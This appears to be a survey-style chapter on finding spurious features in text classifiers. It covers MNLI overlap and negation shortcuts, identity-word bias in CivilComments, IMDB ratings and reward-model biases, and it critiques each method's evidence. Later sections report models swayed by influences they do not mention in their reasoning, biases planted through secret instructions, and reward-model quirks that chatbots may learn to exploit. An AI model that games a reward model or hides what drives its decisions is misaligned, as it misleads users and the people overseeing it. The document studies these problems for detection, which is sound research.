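The results give little reason to prefer the estimated effect to zero, since total accuracy is practically the same and zero has the better group average. With DistilBERT, by contrast, zero lowered total accuracy by 1.8 points and raised the group average by 5.1. "Zero" is also a misleading description, because the added texts evidently weaken the classifier's reliance on the rating without ending it. A classifier that ignored the rating should perform much like the one that never saw it, but this one is far more accurate when the rating agrees with the label than when it doesn't.

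The labelling rule has a more basic weakness, because it changes labels at random. With an effect of 52.5 points and 90% of the low-rated reviews negative, it relabels 58% of those negative reviews as positive when it adds a high rating. A scathing review is as likely to be relabelled as an ambiguous one, even though ratings were kept because they help with ambiguous reviews.

Averaging can hide the effect of negation completely. If a dataset contains "not good" as often as "not bad", removing "not" makes half of these texts more positive and half more negative. The average effect is zero, and enforcing that average would teach the classifier to ignore a word that determines the label in all of these texts.

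In *Causal Effect Regularization*, Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023) developed a related method that tolerates errors in the estimates. It handles several features at once and restricts those with the smallest estimated effects most strongly. They prove that for a simple linear classifier with a separate input for each feature, only the ranking of the effects has to be correct. This would not help with biased labels, which make the ranking wrong too by putting "gay" above "racist".

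### Assumptions about the text

The estimates are valid only if the rest of the text accounts for everything that influences both the feature and the label. This assumption is reasonable when annotators see only the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024) note in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* that many language datasets meet this condition because texts are randomly assigned to annotators.

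IMDB is an exception because its labels come from the score each reviewer gave the film, with 7 or more out of 10 counting as positive and 4 or less as negative. An "8/10" in the review therefore usually restates the score behind the label, and editing it would not change that score. When the rating in the text and the label disagree, the reviewer may be quoting someone else's rating, or the match may not be a rating at all, since a search for "9/" also finds "9/11". Bansal and Sharma acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for these reviews.

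A model must also represent the rest of the text well enough, and Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in how detailed that representation should be. A detailed representation predicts the label better, but it also makes it easier to tell whether the feature was present, which reduces overlap and makes the weights extreme. A cruder one avoids this but may leave out words that influence the label, so the estimate includes their influence too. Lin and colleagues provide a way to calculate how much missing information would reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

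Finally, someone must be able to add or remove the feature without changing anything else. Bansal and Sharma consider this dependence on edited texts a major limitation, and partly for that reason they test only single tokens. Swapping "Treated" for "Untreated" at the start of a comment is easy, but removing "kill" from the middle of a sentence may leave it ungrammatical, and reducing the word overlap between two sentences usually changes their meaning.

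## Inference and toxicity data: a language model proposes the candidates

Bansal and Sharma's method, like most of the tests in earlier sections, needs a list of suspected features to start from. Ravuru and Srivastava have a language model write the list. The model can process more examples than a person would read, and it can propose features that no ranked list of words contains, such as a hypothesis much longer than its premise. They tried this on inference pairs from MNLI and toxic comments from CivilComments, and later on film reviews and ratings of chatbot answers.

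### From unlabelled examples to ten rules

GPT-4o receives 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels. For each batch, it proposes up to five patterns that may correlate with the labels without being necessary for the task. It describes each pattern in words and as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For the negation pattern, the code checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, including "no", "never" and "don't".

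Writing the patterns as code lets a computer check them on every example and always get the same answer. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead asked language models whether a feature was present, the best model's answers matched the code's 93.9% of the time.

On MNLI, GPT-4o produced 625 candidates. Removing duplicates left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, then evaluated each rule's performance on the examples that inspired it, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones, which left 301. Merging rules that had similar descriptions and matched mostly the same examples left 172.

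The next step uses the labels for the first time. It measures how strongly each rule goes with a label by the *odds ratio*:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ count the examples that match the rule, with and without the label in question, and $c$ and $d$ count the examples that don't match it, in the same order. Suppose a negation rule gives these invented counts for 1,500 pairs:

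| | Contradiction | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rule true | 150 | 130 |
| Rule false | 350 | 870 |

The odds of a contradiction are 150/130 = 1.15 for pairs that match the rule and 350/870 = 0.40 for pairs that don't, so the odds ratio is 2.87. The rule's *precision*, the share of matching pairs that are contradictions, is 150/280, or 54%. Its *coverage*, the share of contradictions that match it, is 150/500, or 30%.

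A rule must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test on 70% of the examples, and then again on the other 30%. The first test corrects for the number of rules tested. The pipeline also drops rules that cover more than 90% of a label's examples, since these may be part of the label's definition. It scores the rest by odds ratio, coverage and precision, weighted equally, then removes rules that tend to match the same examples and keeps the ten best.

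### Testing whether the model uses a rule

The ten rules describe the data, and a trained model may not use them. A first screen tests the model on examples where the rule predicts the wrong label. For negation, these are pairs that contain a negation word but are *not* contradictions. The rule passes if the model labels these pairs contradictions more often than pairs without a negation word. All ten rules passed for both models on MNLI and on CivilComments.

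The main test uses counterfactual edits. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the rule becomes false but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the rule is now false, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without being given the old label. If either check fails, GPT-4o rewrites the example again. Ravuru and Srivastava count a rule as confirmed if the edits lower the tested model's probability for the label associated with the rule by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a *p*-value below 0.01.

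The table gives the results for MNLI. The average changes are presumably BERT's, since RoBERTa's were much smaller for some of these rules.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Change (points) | Pairs edited | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words make up over half of the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
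| Shared words make up over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| "All" or similar in one sentence, "nothing" or similar in the other | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
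| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The edits confirmed nine rules on BERT and six on RoBERTa. Three of the ten rules are versions of word overlap and six are versions of negation, so the nine confirmed on BERT are not all separate discoveries. Gururangan and colleagues described the negation and length habits in 2018, and McCoy and colleagues described the word-overlap shortcut in 2019. GPT-4o's training data may well have included descriptions of all three, so finding them again is weak evidence of how it would do on a new dataset.

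### Correlation and reliance come apart

Ravuru and Srivastava use the last rule to argue that a high odds ratio doesn't mean a model relies on the feature. Their conclusion is right, but this rule is poor evidence for it. Its average change of −7.4 points is larger than that of two rules that passed. It failed because only 27 distinct pairs could be tested. They calculate that a test of that size had a 34% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they measured. The result was the same for three separately trained copies of each model, but all of them were tested on the same 27 pairs.

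The odds ratio of 10.01 is also fragile, because it probably comes from only six pairs. In a held-out set of 1,500 pairs, a rule that matches five contradictions and one other pair has an odds ratio of (5/1)/(495/999) = 10.1, a precision of 83% and a coverage of 1.0%, almost exactly the published figures. If the rule did match only six pairs, one more match with a pair that isn't a contradiction would have halved the odds ratio.

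The comparison between BERT and RoBERTa is much better evidence. Both models learned from the same data, and Ravuru and Srivastava tested them on the same edited pairs. For the rule with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's hardly changed (*p* = 0.91). The rule's odds ratio is 5.39 for both models because it depends only on the data. The results for the other two rules that failed on RoBERTa are less clear, with *p*-values of 0.10 (75 pairs) and 0.17 (47 pairs).

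A feature that is only weakly associated with a label can also have a large effect. Only 39% of the pairs with more than two shared words are entailments, hardly more than the 33% expected by chance, yet editing these pairs had the largest effect.

### What the edits change

In the paper's example of an edit, the premise is that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis is that neither may, "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed the hypothesis to say that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown", and removed two instances of "all" from the premise.

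This edit made four of the ten rules false, and any change in the prediction counted towards all four. The standard procedure was to remove several features together, so each figure in the table is an upper limit on what that rule contributes, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. But the edit shows how the test can miss reliance on a feature. "Cannot" is a negation too, and the rule became false only because its list contains "can't" and not "cannot". A model that relies on negation in general could treat both versions alike, which is why the prompt forbade swapping in synonyms.

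Edits may also change the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 had kept it, including 45 of the 50 inference pairs. The five inference failures were borderline, such as "never" becoming "rarely", but even a few label changes matter when the measured effects are small. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a model that used both sentences correctly lowered its probability of contradiction by 60 points on those pairs, the average would fall by 6 points without any shortcut. RoBERTa's predictions barely changed after the "no" or "none" edits, which suggests that label changes were not a serious problem for that rule. There is no similar evidence for the rules confirmed on both models.

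Another difficulty with the overlap rules is that reducing overlap means paraphrasing. This may lower a model's confidence because it has to match different expressions that mean the same thing, which could account for some of the 15-point drop.

The rules' descriptions also don't always match their code. The paper describes the rule about "never" and "nothing" as detecting contradictory absolute terms in both sentences, but the code returns true only when such a word appears in one sentence and not the other. A film-review rule is supposed to find "favorite" near a negation, but its code only looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the review, so "know" satisfies it. Both rules had passed Qwen3-32B's check, so anyone who reuses the pipeline should read the code as well as the description.

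### Identity words and insults in CivilComments

On CivilComments, GPT-4o proposed 1,695 candidates, and again ten survived. Six of these rules are lists that include names for identity groups. Together they cover six of the eight groups the dataset's annotators marked (Black, white, Christian, Muslim, LGBTQ and other religions), but not "male" or "female". The ten words with the highest pointwise mutual information, the word-count statistic from the first section, are all insults and cover none of the groups. GPT-4o received no list of identity terms, though its general knowledge of such biases may have served the same purpose.

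All ten rules passed the edit test on both models, with drops of 24 to 67 points. The largest drop was for derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are genuine features of toxic comments that a toxicity classifier should use. The only step meant to exclude genuine features is the instruction to GPT-4o to propose patterns that the task doesn't need, and it didn't exclude these words.

The edits removed several features at once, so the drops for identity words may have come partly from removing an insult. To check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran a stricter test on BERT that removed one feature and kept the others. Nine rules passed, and only the rule for interjections failed.

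They then retrained the classifier using the nine rules, which divide the training comments into groups, such as harmless comments that mention a religion and toxic ones that do. The method, *deep feature reweighting*, retrains only the model's last layer, using equal numbers of comments from each group. The table shows the mean and standard deviation, over three training runs, of accuracy on the worst of 16 test groups (toxic and harmless comments for each of eight identities).

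| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 59.0 ± 1.3 |
| Top ten words by pointwise mutual information | 64.8 ± 6.9 |
| The same kind of words after the statistical filter | 68.2 ± 0.9 |
| Language model's proposals without the filter | 65.1 ± 4.2 |
| Full pipeline | 71.8 ± 1.9 |

An earlier study reached 70.1% with groups that people labelled by hand, so the rules can apparently replace that labelling. The 3.7-point lead over filtered words is less certain, because the 71.8% comes from the nine rules that passed the stricter edit test, which wasn't applied to the simpler methods. With all ten rules the figure is 70.7 ± 2.8, and the ranges overlap.

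The order also reverses with another retraining method, *product of experts*. It trains a small model only on which rules are true, and the main model learns less from examples that the small model already gets right. The full pipeline reached 66.0% with this method, and the plain list of insults reached 69.3%. Compared with the average of the simpler methods, the pipeline made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight groups, by up to 6.1 points, and less accurate on toxic ones, by up to 5.9 points. Khani and Liang had found the same trade-off when they hid identity words from a classifier. Worst-group accuracy therefore depends on which kind of error dominates, and is a rough guide to how good a list of features is.

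On inference, using the rules with product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test set for word overlap, from 52.4% to 63.8%. The simpler methods all reached about 60.5%, each in a single training run. On the pairs where shared words mislead the model, the pipeline's three runs scored 37%, 51% and 75%, while the simpler methods scored about 40%, so these results are weak evidence of which approach is better.

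### Film reviews: why no rule passed

For SST-2 and IMDB, almost all the selected rules were lists of words that express praise or criticism, such as "stupid", "crap" and "terrible". Their odds ratios averaged about 5. Five rules on SST-2 and eight on IMDB matched enough reviews to test, and the edits confirmed none of them. The average change was 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this the correct result, because such words are what the task measures. They also take it to mean that the models had learned to ignore these correlations.

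That second conclusion doesn't follow, because the edits could hardly have shown reliance on sentiment words. Suppose a review contains the sentence "The acting was terrible". The edit has to remove "terrible", avoid synonyms and keep the review negative, so the new sentence might be "I wanted to leave after the first scene". An accurate classifier labels both versions negative with nearly the same probability, even if it relied entirely on "terrible" in the first. Changing "terrible" to "terrific" and checking whether the prediction flips would test reliance, but that edit changes the correct label, which the pipeline doesn't allow.

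One of the retraining experiments suggests that the IMDB model did use these words. When Ravuru and Srivastava erased the directions associated with the eight rules from its internal representation, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. They point out that erasing directions is much coarser than editing words, so it may also have removed other information.

A label-preserving edit is better understood as a test for *harmful* reliance, where the model loses confidence in the right answer once a cue is removed. The test should not flag genuine features, and it didn't flag them in film reviews. But "idiot" is just as genuine a feature of toxic comments, and removing it had the largest effect in the study. Perhaps comments without open insults are harder to recognise as toxic, which the test can't distinguish from reliance on a shortcut.

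Film reviews were also a poor choice for a case where the pipeline should find nothing. BERT models trained on IMDB rely on ratings such as "8/10", as an earlier section described. A short piece of code could detect a written rating, but none of the ten IMDB rules does. The paper lists only the selected rules, so GPT-4o may never have proposed ratings, or the filters may have dropped them. A low score seems a less likely reason, because one of the ten rules covers only 6% of positive reviews, and written ratings are not much rarer than that. The pipeline missed the best-documented shortcut in this dataset, and its result of zero confirmed features would have wrongly reassured a developer.

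### Features that code cannot express

Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that requiring executable rules limits their method. A line of code can count words or compare lengths, but it can't detect a sarcastic tone or a political theme.

Descriptions in ordinary language avoid this problem. Menon and Srivastava (2024) had two language models work together to describe a text classifier's systematic errors, then used the descriptions to create additional training examples. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) starts from words that are important to a fake-review classifier's predictions but puzzling to people. A language model suggests a broader writing habit that might explain each word, and the researchers test whether that habit predicts fake reviews, including in other data. This could help with the problem Lai and colleagues found, that people can't judge a word like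 "Chicago" on sight.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to larger models that make yes-or-no decisions about job candidates, loans and university admissions. A language model reads 30 applications, without the decisions, and proposes properties that might influence those decisions. For each property, it writes two versions of an application, one with the property and one without. The researchers then count how often the decision differs in each direction, and report only influences that the model making the decisions rarely mentions in its written reasoning.

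No simple rule could define some of the properties they found, such as formality. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. No program can verify the edits, so another language model had to check whether they changed anything else. It rejected 42% of the proposed properties because their edits did. The method would therefore never test a spurious feature that is hard to isolate.

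Arcuschin and colleagues also measured how many biases their method misses. They secretly instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants, and the method detected 34 of the 40 planted biases. Ravuru and Srivastava have no comparable figure. The planted biases were probably easier to find than natural ones, since an instruction can affect every decision.

### Preference data and reward models

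Developers train chatbots partly with a *reward model*, which scores answers and usually learns from people's choices between two answers to the same question. If the reward model gives higher scores to answers with a superficial feature, the chatbot may learn to produce that feature. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the first half of their pipeline on RewardBench2, a benchmark that pairs preferred answers with rejected ones.

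In the safety questions, the strongest rule was a refusal of a request for personal information (odds ratio 161), and every answer that matched it was preferred. Refusing such a request is often right, so this looks like a genuine feature. In another part of the benchmark, answers of more than 300 words were usually rejected (odds ratio 6.4). In the mathematics questions, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with preferred answers. Mentions of Harry Potter's school houses were also associated with preferred answers in a set of questions with several correct answers, presumably because one of the questions was about them.

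Ravuru and Srivastava write that these findings recover known biases of reward models, but they tested no reward model. The benchmark is for evaluating reward models, which need not have learned anything from it. The length finding is the opposite of the known bias, since reward models favour long answers. A benchmark designed to expose that bias would naturally contain long answers that deserve rejection.

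In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) also studied preference data, and they state that they did not test what a model relies on. They used a sparse autoencoder (a kind of network described in the section on images) to reduce the differences between paired answers to 32 features per dataset. A language model only names these features, so the method isn't limited to features that a language model would propose. In votes from LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, a refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points when length was held constant. In RewardBench2's safety questions, refusals were more likely to be preferred. Whether refusals are preferred thus depends on who built the dataset and for what purpose.

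Other researchers tested the models themselves. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and language models acting as judges chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of comparisons. Across all the biases tested, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examines five reward models, including the one that ranked first on RewardBench2. In both studies, the researchers chose the biases in advance.

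In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases in the leading reward model Skywork-V2-8B, then tested them. They gave the language model several answers to a question, with their scores, and asked it what the high-scoring answers had in common. Other models then added or removed the suggested property, and the researchers compared the scores. They returned the most promising suggestions to a language model to generate variations.

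They count a property as a bias only if the reward model prefers answers that have it and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers answers that don't. UNMASK lacks this check, which would keep an insult rule in a toxicity task from being counted as a bias, provided that the second model judges well. Of 17 candidates, ten held up on new questions. The strangest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics. Claude preferred the answers with triple spaces only 3% of the time. The search started from one answer with a typing error and moved from spelling mistakes to repeated words, then to extra spaces, which a person would probably not have thought to test.

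Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested when proposals fail, by adding artificial preferences to a reward model. Their language model most often found a property when it appeared in only some of the sampled answers, and usually missed it when nearly all or almost none had it. The same may apply to batches of 40 reviews, where a rare rating could easily go unnoticed.

Two related systems differ mainly in the input they give the language model. *BiasScope* (2026) gives it the mistakes of a language model that grades answers, along with the grader's explanations of those mistakes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has it explain a reward model's choices between pairs of answers, and keeps only the explanations that pass a counterfactual test. It identified six likely biases from 50 pairs. Retraining the reward models on examples that targeted such biases improved them more than retraining on the same amount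 of general preference data.

### Does the language model need the data?

Ravuru and Srivastava repeated the discovery stage on MNLI with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. It proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten selected rules in about half an hour, for about $3. The method evidently doesn't depend on GPT-4o, but the agreement could mean that the published shortcuts were in both models' training data.

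Karvonen and colleagues studied a different setting, in which researchers had credited an interpretability tool with suggesting the cause of a chatbot's odd behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Opus, given only a description of the behaviour, named the same cause within its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tried to limit such guessing by not telling their language model that it was looking for biases in a reward model.

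Ravuru and Srivastava compared their pipeline with unfiltered proposals, but not with proposals made without the data. The simplest way to test this would be to describe the inference task to GPT-4o, show it no examples and ask for likely shortcuts. If the resulting list were much the same as the one made with the data, reading 5,000 examples would have added little on MNLI, and only a dataset with unfamiliar shortcuts could show how much reading examples helps.
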